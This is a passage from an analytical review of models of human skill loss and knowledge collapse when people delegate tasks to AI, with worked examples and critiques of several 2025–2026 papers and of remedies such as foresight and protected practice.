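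In simulations, the boundary moves up for people with little skill and can move down for people with more, because skilled users get more out of the AI and so have more reason to keep using it. Full reliance also leads to much larger errors: when the user's skill reaches zero, the AI at 0.8 performs at only 0.4, and the error is 0.36 instead of 0.04. A programmer who can no longer tell the AI what to build would lose far more than someone who has the AI decline meetings.

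### Skills that nobody remembers having

The model describes a person's ability with one number, so it predicts the same future for a lapsed expert and a beginner with the same *s*, even though the expert would probably relearn faster. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) makes this worse, because it makes learning very slow when *s* is near zero. Someone at 0.01 who gives up AI entirely needs more than seven times as long to reach 0.5 as someone who starts at 0.4. That may be realistic for a beginner, but it is far too pessimistic for a lapsed writer with twenty years' experience.

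Few people would lose a skill entirely, so a more general version of the model lets unused skill fade to a base level instead of zero. If that level is 0.3, the delegation share at the saddle rises from 0.11 to 0.17 for an AI at 0.8. There are still two stable states, but people can delegate somewhat more before they tip into full reliance.

Huang and Vishnoi also model two skills that contribute to the same task and fade at different rates. The boundary becomes a surface, and the faster-fading skill stays lower throughout. But they use a single delegation share for both skills, whereas the evidence suggests that each kind of task has its own loop.

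### Adding easy and hard tasks

All tasks in the model are alike, so a person can delegate more of them but can't start delegating simpler ones. The model therefore lacks the delegation threshold that Eliav's loop is about.

A spread of tasks would add one. The extension that follows is not in Huang and Vishnoi's paper. Let tasks vary evenly in complexity *c* from 0 to 1, and let errors on a task be proportional to its complexity. Using the AI also costs some friction *f*, which is the same for every task and which the person weighs as if it were an error of that size. She delegates a task when

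*c(1 − s)² > f + c(1 − A)²*

so her threshold is

*c\* = f / [(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]*

as long as she is worse than the AI. This has the same form as the lower edge in the earlier calculation, with errors in place of minutes. The bracket that made delegation grow in the model now sits underneath the friction and sets which tasks she keeps. With an AI at 0.8 and *f* = 0.02, a person at 0.7 delegates everything above a complexity of 0.40. If her skill falls to 0.6, the threshold drops to 0.17.

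She now delegates a share 1 − *c\** of her tasks, so her skill level determines how much she delegates, as in the loop-gain formula. Suppose she adjusts immediately and gets the same amount of practice from every task she keeps. Combining the threshold with the skill equation for Δ = 2 then gives the following results.

| Friction *f* | Skill below which she becomes reliant | Skill if reliant | Tasks she still does herself |
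|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | none | no reliant state | all, in the end |
| 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 12% |
| 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 2% |

With high friction, even an unskilled person keeps enough easy tasks to practise on, and she works her way up to full skill. With low friction, she keeps too few, and a second stable state appears. In this version of the model, letting delegation respond to skill therefore produces two stable states only when the AI takes little trouble to use. Adding an AI button to an email program could create a trap even if the AI itself didn't improve.

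The assumption that all tasks give equal practice probably matters a lot. If easy tasks teach her little, the 12% she still does would not keep her at 0.06. The formula also assumes that she knows where the AI does better work. Zhang and Deniz (2024), cited by Huang and colleagues, found that workers relied more on AI advice for harder tasks even though the AI was less accurate on them. Such workers would delegate the tasks that teach them most and also get worse results.

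### If people can't overtake the AI

The fourth theorem requires the unaided person to eventually become better than the AI. The model ensures this by assuming that practice always leads to perfect work and that the AI always falls short of it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) makes a similar assumption in a model of junior researchers, where AI does better than an unskilled researcher but worse than a skilled one.

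The long-run loss begins only when someone who never used AI would have overtaken it, which can take decades. Suppose she starts at 0.4 and needs three months of practice to reach 0.5. Under the model's skill equation, she would overtake an AI at 0.8 after about 21 months, one at 0.95 after about seven years, and one at 0.99 after 35 years, at about the time she would retire.

She may also never become better than the AI. Suppose practice can take her no further than 0.7, while the AI is at 0.8. The AI then always does better work than she does, so if she delegates at all, she ends up delegating everything. Her error is then 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the best she could have done alone. Delegating no longer worsens her long-run performance, but she still loses the ability to work without AI.

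Whether that is bad depends on things outside the model, such as whether she ever has to work without AI or notice its mistakes. Most people would accept the trade for long division, but presumably not for a doctor who has to do a colonoscopy on the day the software fails.

### If people want to save effort

In the model, people delegate only because the AI does better work. This is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' experiments, where people used a chatbot even for easy tasks on which it slowed them down. The bracketed term leaves out convenience, habit and mistaken beliefs about speed.

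The people in the model also compare only today's errors and ignore how delegating today affects their skill next year. Huang and Vishnoi conclude that the central cause of the long-run damage is the stability of the system, "not incentives or misalignment". But this is true only if we leave the future out of a person's incentives. Someone who cared about next year's work and understood the equations would delegate less, at least while she was still learning.

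Fudenberg and Levine start with people who do look ahead. If these people have no trouble with self-control, the arrival of AI can't make them worse off by their own standards, because they won't use it where it would harm them. AI can make them worse off when immediate rewards are tempting and resisting them takes effort. For example, a junior researcher chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger reward later. With AI she is more likely to succeed while she is unskilled, but she learns nothing. The larger the reward she could have today, the harder it is for her to hold out for the later one.

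AI can then change what she does even if she never uses it. Suppose she succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% with AI, and that success is worth 1 in the short project and 2 in the long one. If resisting temptation is moderately hard for her (1.5 in the paper's formula), the long project is worth 0.56 to her and the short one 0.40, so she chooses the long one. Once AI is available, the reward she is resisting doubles. Working without AI is then worth −0.16 on the long project and 0.16 on the short one. If she cares enough about the future, she still refuses AI, but she switches to the short project.

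Fudenberg and Levine also find cases that contradict the feedback loop. Without AI, a researcher may prefer to remain unskilled because a skilled person faces bigger temptations. AI brings big temptations to the unskilled too, so staying unskilled has less of an advantage and she may decide to learn. This result depends heavily on their account of self-control, and they offer no data on how often it happens.

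Convenience can enter the two-equation model more simply. The derivation below is also not Huang and Vishnoi's, although they add a cost of delegating to the same place as a possible remedy. Let *e* be the effort that delegating saves, in the same units as the errors. If *e* = 0.04, a person is willing to accept an extra error of 0.04 to avoid doing the task. The delegation equation becomes

*p′ = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − A)² + e]*

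A small *e* has the same effect on delegation as a better AI. The person at 0.7 who delegates a fifth of her tasks did not become reliant on an AI at 0.5. If *e* is 0.2, she is as inclined to delegate to it as she would be to an AI at 0.78 if only quality mattered. The saddle moves to a delegation share of 0.13, which puts her on the reliant side. She ends up delegating everything to an AI whose work is much worse than hers was at the start.

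For a person at full skill, the first term in the bracket is zero, which leaves *e* − (1 − *A*)². If *e* is large enough to exceed (1 − *A*)², the bracket is positive for her and for everyone less skilled. The high-skill state is then no longer stable, the tipping boundary disappears, and everyone who delegates at all ends up reliant.

For an AI at 0.5, the effort saving *e* has to exceed 0.25, which is a lot of error to accept. This limit falls to 0.04 at 0.8 and 0.0025 at 0.95, so as AI gets better, a slight preference for the easier option is enough to exceed it. If *e* is only just above the limit, though, a skilled person who delegates little may take decades to change.

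Nobody seems to have measured *e*. A researcher could measure it by offering people an AI of known quality and seeing how much worse its work can get before they do the task themselves. Friction reduces *e*. For someone who enjoys writing her own letters, *e* may be negative.

Above the limit, losing skill also speeds up the move to full delegation but doesn't change the outcome. The bracket would be positive even for someone whose skill never faded, so she too would delegate more and more until she delegated everything.

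## Other models: sudden collapse, mixed effects and shared knowledge

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, whether a person tips into reliance depends on her skill and habits as well as on the AI. In *The enrichment paradox* (March 2026), Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, electrical engineers in South Korea, make the bolder prediction that human ability will collapse abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance.

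### A threshold at 0.85

Their model also has two equations. With *s* for skill, *p* for the delegation share and *A* for the AI's skill, as before, these are

*s′ = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp*

*p′ = p(1 − p)[γ(A − s) + δp̄]*

In the skill equation, α sets how fast people learn from practice and β how fast they forget without it. The constant ε, normally 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. In the delegation equation, a person delegates more when the AI is better than she is, at a speed set by γ. The last term represents social pressure, where *p̄* is the average delegation share of the people around her and δ is how strongly it influences her. A woman who writes better than the AI may therefore still delegate more because her colleagues do. This cannot happen in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

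Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people over 200 time steps. At the start, everyone had a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. At each step, whether a person did her task or delegated it was random, and her skill and the share of tasks she delegated also changed slightly at random. The AI was unavailable in 5% of the steps. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times for each level of AI skill and averaged people's skill over the last 20 steps.

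| AI skill | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The average skill of 0.594 may not be close to any simulated person's skill, because some people keep a high skill while others lose nearly all of theirs. The average falls steeply when more people move from the high-skill group to the low-skill group.

### Where the threshold comes from

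In the equations, full skill with no delegation stops being a stable state only when the AI reaches 1, not at 0.85. Below 1, there are two stable states with a tipping boundary between them, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold of 0.85 to chance. As the AI improves, the boundary moves closer to the skilled state, so a smaller run of bad luck is enough to push someone across it.

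Where people start may matter more than luck. The equations can be solved without randomness, using the paper's standard settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and an AI at 0.85. A person who starts as in the simulation, with a skill of 0.8 and a delegation share of 10%, first improves to about 0.84. But she and everyone around her keep delegating more, and within 30 time units they delegate nearly everything. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.95 and a delegation share of 2% ends up fully skilled with the same AI, as long as her colleagues are like her. Without the social term, even the first person recovers.

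Under these equations, the simulated people started on the reliant side of the boundary, so they would become dependent even without bad luck. The paper's supplement also reports a threshold near 0.85 for the equations without randomness. That is hard to explain by chance, but it makes sense if the calculation began from a similar starting point. The threshold would probably have been different if the simulated people had started with more skill or delegated less.

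The threshold's exact position is also difficult to check, because the printed equations leave out a setting that affects it. The paper calls this setting scope, meaning the share of people's cognitive tasks that a tool can do. The simulation gives AI a scope of 0.70, and a higher value lowers the threshold. Park and colleagues also use scope to explain why calculators have been harmless. They give calculators a scope of 0.01 and the AI of 2030 a scope of 0.80, and describe these values as order-of-magnitude estimates.

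### How much the data support it

To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues took one figure from each of four lines of research.

| Skill | Loss they assume | Period | Forgetting rate β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Finding growths in colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
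| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

They calculated each rate as

*β = −ln(1 − loss) / time*

Fitting one number to one observation always reproduces the observed loss exactly, so any other loss would have fitted just as well, as the researchers acknowledge. The formula also describes only exponential forgetting and has no equation for delegation, so it cannot test whether losing skill makes people delegate more.

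Some of the losses are doubtful too. The 17% is a gap between two groups of students, one of which learned less. The 30% comes from a correlation between GPS use and memory decline, but a correlation does not give the size of a decline. The 38% is the share of pilots who failed certain tasks. The paper treats it as a 38% loss of average ability, although the pilots who passed may have lost nothing.

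In the more ambitious test, Park and colleagues fitted their skill equation to mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' school performance. The data covered 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with 102 data points. With three fitted numbers, the equation accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

The fit leaves out the feedback, so it is less impressive than it looks. The calculation replaces the delegation share with each country's rate of internet adoption, taken from the data, so falling mathematics scores cannot increase anyone's reliance on technology. The data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

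Internet adoption is an odd substitute for delegation. In Sweden, for example, 97% of people are online, so the equation treats students there as delegating 97% of their mathematics. If adoption stayed at that level, the fitted equation implies that Swedish students' ability would fall almost to zero over several centuries. Scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as curriculum changes, demographic shifts and the pandemic, and Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish a cause.

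They argue that their equation is better than simpler ones because it needs fewer fitted numbers. Straight lines for each country fit the scores better (R² = 0.981) but use 30 numbers, and exponential curves (0.961) use 16. They compare the models using BIC, a statistic that penalises extra numbers, where lower is better. Their equation has a BIC of 521, compared with 541 for the straight lines and 547 for the curves. But 15 of the exponential model's 16 numbers are the countries' starting levels, and their differential equation also needs one for each country. Counting those would add about 69 points to its BIC and make it the worst of the three.

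The average score across wealthy countries fell by 5.6% in two decades, less than the model predicted. The researchers called this "itself a validating prediction", arguing that calculator-level tools are safe. They would presumably have treated a large fall as support for the model too.

Their own figures for AI raise another difficulty. They compare AI systems with human experts on four tests covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57, but GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023, at 0.86. GPT-4.1 was at 0.96 in April 2025, a level at which the simulated people lose nearly all their skill.

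Studies of independent ability have not found such a collapse. Some show modest losses and others show none. This doesn't refute the model, because its 200 steps have no fixed length and could stand for months or decades. The paper also notes that test scores may overstate what AI can do at work. It says that current evidence supports its forgetting rates but not its threshold.

### Whether the collapse is irreversible

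The paper's equations do not imply its most alarming claim, that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. If that claim were true, Eliav's hope that the loop is reversible would be badly mistaken.

If the AI is removed, *p* is zero and the skill equation becomes

*s′ = α(s + ε)(1 − s)*

The time a person needs to get from no skill to half skill is then

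*t = ln(102) / 1.01α ≈ 4.6/α*

for ε = 0.01. With α at 0.05, that is about 92 time units. The paper's supplement gives roughly 2,000, or 100/α. That figure seems to come from treating the very slow initial rate of learning, αε, as if it never increased. In the equation, learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε, which is much closer to 92.

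Losing the skill is not especially quick either. With β at 0.03, a person who delegates everything takes about 154 time units to fall from full skill to 0.01, which is longer than it takes to climb back to half skill.

In this model, people can be stuck only while they keep delegating, so taking the AI away lets them recover. If ε were exactly zero, a person with no skill could never recover, but no beginner could ever have learned the skill either.

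### When AI can help as well as harm

One objection to these pessimistic results is that people who delegate one kind of work can get better at another. Park and colleagues modelled this with two skills that share a person's time. If AI takes over only one skill and the person spends all the time saved on the other, her average skill ends up slightly higher than before. Once the AI is good at both, she loses both. The model assumes that AI affects a skill only by reducing practice, so it leaves out anything she might learn from the AI.

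Jolakoski and colleagues allow AI to help or harm. Their model, dated September 2026, describes two broad abilities: fluid intelligence, *X*, or reasoning, and crystallised intelligence, *Y*, the knowledge and skill that people build up by learning. Both use a scale like that of an IQ test, with time in years. Without AI, the equations are roughly

*X′ = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y*

*Y′ = 2.13 + 0.161X − 0.155Y*

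The abilities settle at about 88 and 105. The researchers chose these values to illustrate ordinary ageing, in which reasoning declines between the ages of 20 and 60 while knowledge grows a little.

Reasoning and knowledge reinforce each other. In the long run, one extra point of reasoning adds about 1.04 points of knowledge, and one extra point of knowledge adds about 0.51 points of reasoning. Multiplying the two gives a loop gain of 0.53, which is low enough for the loop to settle.

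AI acts by changing any of the four numbers that multiply *X* or *Y*. The size of its effect depends on *R*, its capability relative to the person's, through the factor

*R⁴ / (R⁴ + 1)*

The researchers used one frontier model's benchmark scores to estimate *R* at 0.54. At that value, AI has 8% of its maximum effect, compared with the 50% it would have at equal capability.

The model has no variable for delegation. In the model, AI affects a person equally whether she never uses it or uses it for everything, so the model can't represent anyone choosing to hand over simpler tasks. It contains a different feedback, in which the AI usually becomes stronger relative to a person as her abilities fall, and its effect on her grows.

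#### Decline, gain or some of each

Because the two abilities support each other, both end up lower if AI worsens only one of the four numbers, and higher if it improves only one.

The result is less obvious when AI both makes reasoning fade faster and makes it contribute more to knowledge. For example, a student might think less for herself but learn more from each problem she does think about. Let *n* be the largest fraction by which AI speeds up the fading, and *q* the largest fraction by which it raises the contribution. If *q* is less than *n*, reasoning and knowledge both fall. If *q* is between *n* and 1.89*n*, knowledge rises but reasoning falls. Above 1.89*n*, both rise, because the extra knowledge supports reasoning enough to make up for the faster fading. The 1.89 is 1 divided by the loop gain of 0.53.

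| Maximum harm *n* | Maximum help *q* | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −5.8 points | −4.1 points |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | −2.1 points | +3.4 points |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | +2.3 points | +12.2 points |

Nobody has measured *n* or *q*, so we can't tell from the model which row applies to real people. Under this model, proof of some harm to reasoning would not be enough to predict a general decline.

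#### Losing the stable state

Under harsher assumptions, the stable state disappears. This happens most easily when AI weakens what reasoning contributes to knowledge. The maximum reduction has to be more than 123% of the original contribution, so an AI at full strength would make the contribution negative.

With a maximum reduction of 150%, the stable state vanishes when reasoning has fallen to about 51 and knowledge to about 33, leaving no pair of positive scores at which a person could settle. At that point, AI is reducing the contribution by about 64%, and its capability relative to the person has risen from 0.54 to about 0.93. The AI's own score has nevertheless fallen from 52 to 33, because the model ties its capability partly to human ability. As the limit approaches, the time constant for recovering from even a small setback rises from 28 years to 431.

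These thresholds depend on how much of what maintains knowledge comes from reasoning and how much from a constant term, which the ageing data can't determine. In the standard version, reasoning supplies 87% and the constant supplies 13%. If the constant supplied 30%, the maximum reduction would have to exceed 187% instead of 123%. If it supplied nothing, 89% would be enough.

The model can also produce cycles, in which reasoning and knowledge rise and fall indefinitely. For this to happen, AI must make knowledge a substitute for reasoning, so that knowing more makes people reason worse, while reasoning still builds knowledge. AI must also make reasoning reinforce itself instead of fading. One cycle lasts 31.5 years, with the reasoning score moving between about 9 and 43. On an IQ scale, 9 is six standard deviations below average. The model produced no cycles when both scores were kept between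 40 and 140, so the cycles are best treated as a mathematical curiosity.

Jolakoski and colleagues varied AI's effects over a range instead of estimating them, and they call irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question". Their model is about general abilities, and there is less evidence that AI harms these than that it harms particular skills.

#### Working together

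A person may also do better work with AI than either could do alone. Di Santi and Florida (2026) looked for this effect in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, using a simulation of 1,000 people with six skills each. They set people to use AI always, about half the time or hardly ever. In the middle group, they also let dependence on AI increase its use, which resembles the habit route more than the skill route. The simulated people learned about 48 times faster from doing a task themselves than from doing it with AI.

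No group did better than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The middle group did between 0.6% and 8.3% worse, and removing skill loss entirely did not change that. A gain became possible only after the researchers added a term that let people's remaining skill improve the AI's work. The simulation shows what follows if AI simply replaces a person's effort on each task. It used no human data, so it can't show how often real people work that way.

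By the end of the simulation, unaided ability was hardly changing in any group. Even people who had delegated everything were stable, because they had already lost most of their skill. Researchers who began testing people only after years of heavy AI use could find the same stability and wrongly conclude that AI had done them no harm.

### When one person's learning helps others

So far, the person who delegates has been the one who loses skill. She may also deprive other people of knowledge, because what one person works out can often help many others. Economists call such an effect on others an externality.

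Suppose 1,000 programmers each run into a different bug. Working out the cause takes an hour, and the fix is worth 80 minutes to the programmer who needs it. A programmer who works out her bug then posts an explanation, which takes no extra time and saves each of the others 0.1 minutes on average, or about 100 minutes in total.

Without AI, each programmer gains 20 minutes from solving her own bug and about 100 from everyone else's explanations. Suppose an AI offers a free fix worth 70 minutes. Working out the bug herself would gain her only 10 minutes more for an hour's effort, so she accepts the fix and has no explanation to post. Everyone makes the same sensible choice, so each programmer ends up with 70 minutes instead of 120. If the AI's fix were worth only 15 minutes, the programmers would still work out their own bugs, and nobody would lose anything.

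The numbers are invented, but Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study the same problem in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how shares and bonds work. Specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as how much risk she can bear. The same effort to learn gives people both kinds, and a little of the general knowledge they produce becomes available to the rest of their community.

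AI gives people advice about their own situations, so they have less reason to make the effort to learn. The community then produces less general knowledge, and because existing knowledge goes out of date, the stock begins to shrink.

That creates a feedback loop because the two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning each is worth more when a person has more of the other. Someone who doesn't know what a bond is gains little from working out how much risk she can bear. As general knowledge declines, learning becomes less worthwhile, so people make even less effort and general knowledge declines further.

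If people cut back sharply on learning when AI improves, the model has two stable outcomes. The community either keeps a large stock of general knowledge or loses it entirely, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. As AI improves, more starting points lead to collapse, and once it is accurate enough, all of them do. The AI's personalised advice may still be excellent, but people no longer have the general knowledge they need to use it.

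Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off overall. Welfare rises with accuracy at first and later falls, so the best level of accuracy is below the maximum. Better ways of sharing what people learn, such as forums and open repositories, always raise welfare in the model.

Later generations in this model inherit less knowledge because earlier ones contributed less. Unlike in Eliav's loop, nobody loses a skill through lack of practice, because each person lives for only one period. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, people can refuse the AI if they foresee their own loss of skill and have enough self-control. Foresight would not solve the problem here, because most of the loss falls on others. A programmer who refuses the AI makes all the effort herself but gets only a small share of the benefit.

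#### What the collapse depends on

The outcome depends heavily on how much people reduce their own learning. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary of the working paper, notes that where learning is hard to avoid, as in professions with mandatory training, AI reduces shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. This presumably applies to much of medicine and law.

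AI might also produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI generates data without human effort, some knowledge survives even in the collapsed state. They assume that such data can't fully replace what people learn. If AI became as good as people at discovering new general knowledge, the argument would be much weaker, at least while people could use what AI discovered.

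Another objection, from Robbins in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that the model has identical cohorts that never overlap. She argues that adding the missing older generation would change the results about stability. Older people who learned before AI could keep passing on what they know. But today's experts will retire, and if their successors have learned less, overlapping generations may delay a collapse without preventing it. The outcome would depend on how much older people can teach those who see little reason to learn.

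A related model by the economist Enrique Ide (2025), which Acemoglu and colleagues describe, does include contact between generations. Firms automate entry-level work, so novices spend less time with experts and fail to pick up the tacit knowledge that people learn by working alongside someone. This reduces growth in the long run. Here the firm decides to delegate, so a novice who wants to practise may have no job in which to do it.

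The way AI pools shared knowledge can also harm it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that if an AI system updates too quickly on what it gathers, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a wide range of conditions. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning. Replacing several specialised systems with a single global one worsens learning about at least one subject.

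The evidence for a decline in shared knowledge is suggestive at best. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as people turned to AI for help. Other research found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But fewer posts do not necessarily mean less shared knowledge, because programmers may now be asking an AI routine questions that others had already answered many times. A drop in answers to new and difficult questions would be more worrying, because no AI could have learned those answers from earlier posts.

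### The models compared

None of these models has been tested against records that follow both what people delegate and how well they work without AI.

| Model | Variables | What drives delegation | Is recovery possible? | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | Skill and delegation share | The AI does better work than the person | Yes, if something reduces her delegation enough | None |
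| *The enrichment paradox* | Skill and delegation share | The AI is more skilled, and other people delegate | Yes, if the AI is removed; half of full skill returns in about 4.6/α | One figure for each of four skills; mathematics scores and internet adoption in 15 countries |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | Fluid and crystallised intelligence, AI capability | Not modelled | Yes, while a stable state exists, but very slowly near its limit | Illustrative ageing figures and one AI model's benchmark scores |
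| Di Santi and Florida | Six skills and the rate of AI use | A rate set by the researchers, plus past dependence in the middle group | Not simulated | None from people |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Shared general knowledge, learning effort, AI accuracy | AI advice makes a person's own effort less worthwhile | Yes, with a pause in AI use followed by a limit on its accuracy | None fitted |

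## What can slow, stop or reverse the loop

The people in the two-equation models don't look ahead. Someone who saw the loss of skill coming might delegate less. She might also keep her skill through other work, follow a rule that makes her practise, or use an assistant that prompts her to try first. Support for these remedies ranges from randomised trials to simulation alone.

### Foresight

Economists have a model of people who form habits knowingly. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, applied it to cigarettes, alcohol and heroin, but also to work, music and religion. A person consumes an amount *c* now and carries a stock *S* of past consumption, which grows with use and fades at a rate δ:

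*S′ = c − δS*

The stock changes how much she gains from consuming more today. She knows this, so she weighs both what each unit costs now and the harm it will do her later.

The model applies to AI if *c* is the number of tasks a person delegates. The more letters a woman has delegated, the weaker her writing becomes and the more she gains by delegating the next one. With foresight, she would weigh the lost practice against the benefit of delegating each letter.

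She may still form the habit. In the model, consuming more today leads to consuming more later if

*(σ + 2δ) × a > b*

Here σ is her impatience, *a* is how much past use raises the value of using more now, and *b* is how quickly the harm from each extra unit grows as the stock builds up. If *a* = 1, *b* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the left side is 0.25 for a patient person with σ = 0.05. That is less than *b*, so the habit doesn't reinforce itself. For an impatient person with σ = 0.2, the left side is 0.4, so it does. Faster fading also makes the habit more likely to reinforce itself, because the harm doesn't last. By the same logic, people have least reason to protect a skill that comes back quickly.

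If past use affects current use strongly enough, Becker and Murphy's model has a tipping point much like Huang and Vishnoi's boundary, and a stressful period can push someone across it. A student who delegates every essay during one bad term might keep doing so after the term ends. But their example is fairly reassuring, since most American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam stopped after they came home.

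Good habits can also reinforce themselves. Becker and Murphy mention jogging as an example, and writing may be similar. A woman who writes her own letters gets better at it, may enjoy it more, and so has more reason to write the next one herself.

Their evidence that people look ahead is that cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% in the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on the dangers of smoking in 1964. They argue that people who ignored the future would not have reacted to harm decades away. However, Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly. If the same is true of AI, foresight will least protect students, who have the most left to learn. The philosopher Jon Elster also objected that many addicts are torn and want help restraining themselves, which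 does not seem to fit the idea that they are carrying out a plan.

Smokers had official warnings about the harm, but someone deciding whether to delegate her emails to AI has no comparable estimate of how much skill she will lose.

### When it makes sense to let a skill go

A person who understands the loop may still sensibly let a skill go. Suppose that keeping up her letter-writing takes 8 extra hours a year, and that without the skill she would lose 20 hours in any year when she needed it. Practice is worthwhile only if the chance of needing the skill is above 40% a year (8 ÷ 20). If a doctor's skill also takes 8 hours a year to maintain, but its loss would do harm equivalent to 1,000 hours in any year when it was needed, the threshold is 0.8%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a doctor could reasonably give up long division and keep practising colonoscopy.

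History offers some support for letting skills go. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that Plato condemned writing on similar grounds, yet few people think literacy has weakened human thought. Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that calculators do little or no harm to adults who already know the mathematics. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that earlier tools often led people to reorganise their mental work and specialise. They object to unstructured delegation, where people hand over judgement without taking on any new role, rather than to the loss of skills as such.

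The calculation only works if the doctor correctly estimates how much time a lapse would lose her. If she thinks it would lose her 500 hours when the real figure is 1,000, she will stop practising whenever the chance of needing the skill is below 1.6%, which is twice the correct cutoff. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study misjudged how many seconds AI saved them, which is much easier to observe.

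She may also need the skill more often than she expects, because she needs it whenever the AI might be wrong as well as during the rare outage. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* gives the example of lawyers arguing cases unlike any the courts have seen. AI helps much less with these cases, and whether it helps at all depends largely on the user's own expertise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that experts over-rely on AI too, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

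Foresight does little to protect a worker's skills if someone else decides how much AI she uses. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a decision-maker who sets a worker's AI use and fully anticipates her loss of skill. The worker can still end up worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without AI. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), this happens when the decision-maker plans over a shorter period than the worker's career, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to her personally. For example, a manager who expects to move on in two years may be making the right choice for himself.

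The University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model* lists remedies such as judging performance over longer periods and giving novices more support than experts. *The Capability Transfer* argues for regular assessments without AI, because workers who have stopped learning can still produce good work with AI.

Even people who think ahead may practise less as AI gets better. In an extension of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, foresight slows the loss of skill but doesn't prevent it. Low-skilled users who care about the future put in more effort than those who don't, but their effort still falls as AI gives them more help.

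### Practising something else

People who delegate routine work might use the time for harder work, or become good at supervising AI. Heydari separates three things that are easy to confuse in a study: capability (what a person can do), reliance (their pattern of dependence on AI) and delegation (how much they actually hand over). Capability has several parts, so a programmer who writes less code may get worse at writing it but better at spotting mistakes in it.

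Two people who score the same without AI can also differ in how useful they are when working with it. In Heydari's example, two histories of practice both lead to 68% accuracy but make people good at different cases. Someone who is good at the cases the AI gets wrong can correct its mistakes, while someone who is good at the cases it already gets right adds little.

Supervising an AI may not keep people practising, because checking becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. Suppose a worker can check an answer in 5 minutes and always finds any error, while an error that gets through wastes 100 minutes. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking avoids an average loss of 10 minutes, so it is worth the 5 minutes. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, checking avoids an average loss of only 2 minutes, so she stops. She is still able to check at that point, and Heydari suggests that rewards or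 clearer responsibility could bring the effort back. If she stops for years and loses the ability, she may need retraining.

Heydari also simulates a workplace in which three specialists each oversee an AI, with time for only one review per period. Reviewing makes the specialist better at correcting errors and can also improve the AI. Choosing each review based on how the specialists and AIs have developed produces about 11% more successful work, after costs, than spreading reviews evenly at random. But nobody in the simulation forgets, so it cannot show whether supervising an AI maintains the skill of doing the work oneself.

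There is some evidence on what people do with the time AI saves them. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms. The researchers gave a random selection of the workers an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the experiment, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of the users' tasks. Many of them probably took the saved time as a shorter day, which is a benefit but doesn't replace any lost practice.

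*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) found, by contrast, that open-source developers who got free access to an AI coding assistant shifted their work towards coding and away from managing projects. This looks like a move towards their main skill, but they had the assistant's help with the extra coding, so we can't tell how much of it was practice.

### Protected practice

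Another approach is to require people to do some work themselves. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) use the two equations in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* to examine three remedies that would move the tipping boundary.

If people cut their delegation twice as fast as usual when their own work beats the AI's, a wider range of starting points leads to full skill. But this change has no effect on anyone who is worse than the AI, so the boundary stays where it was for beginners. It also helps fewer people as AI improves.

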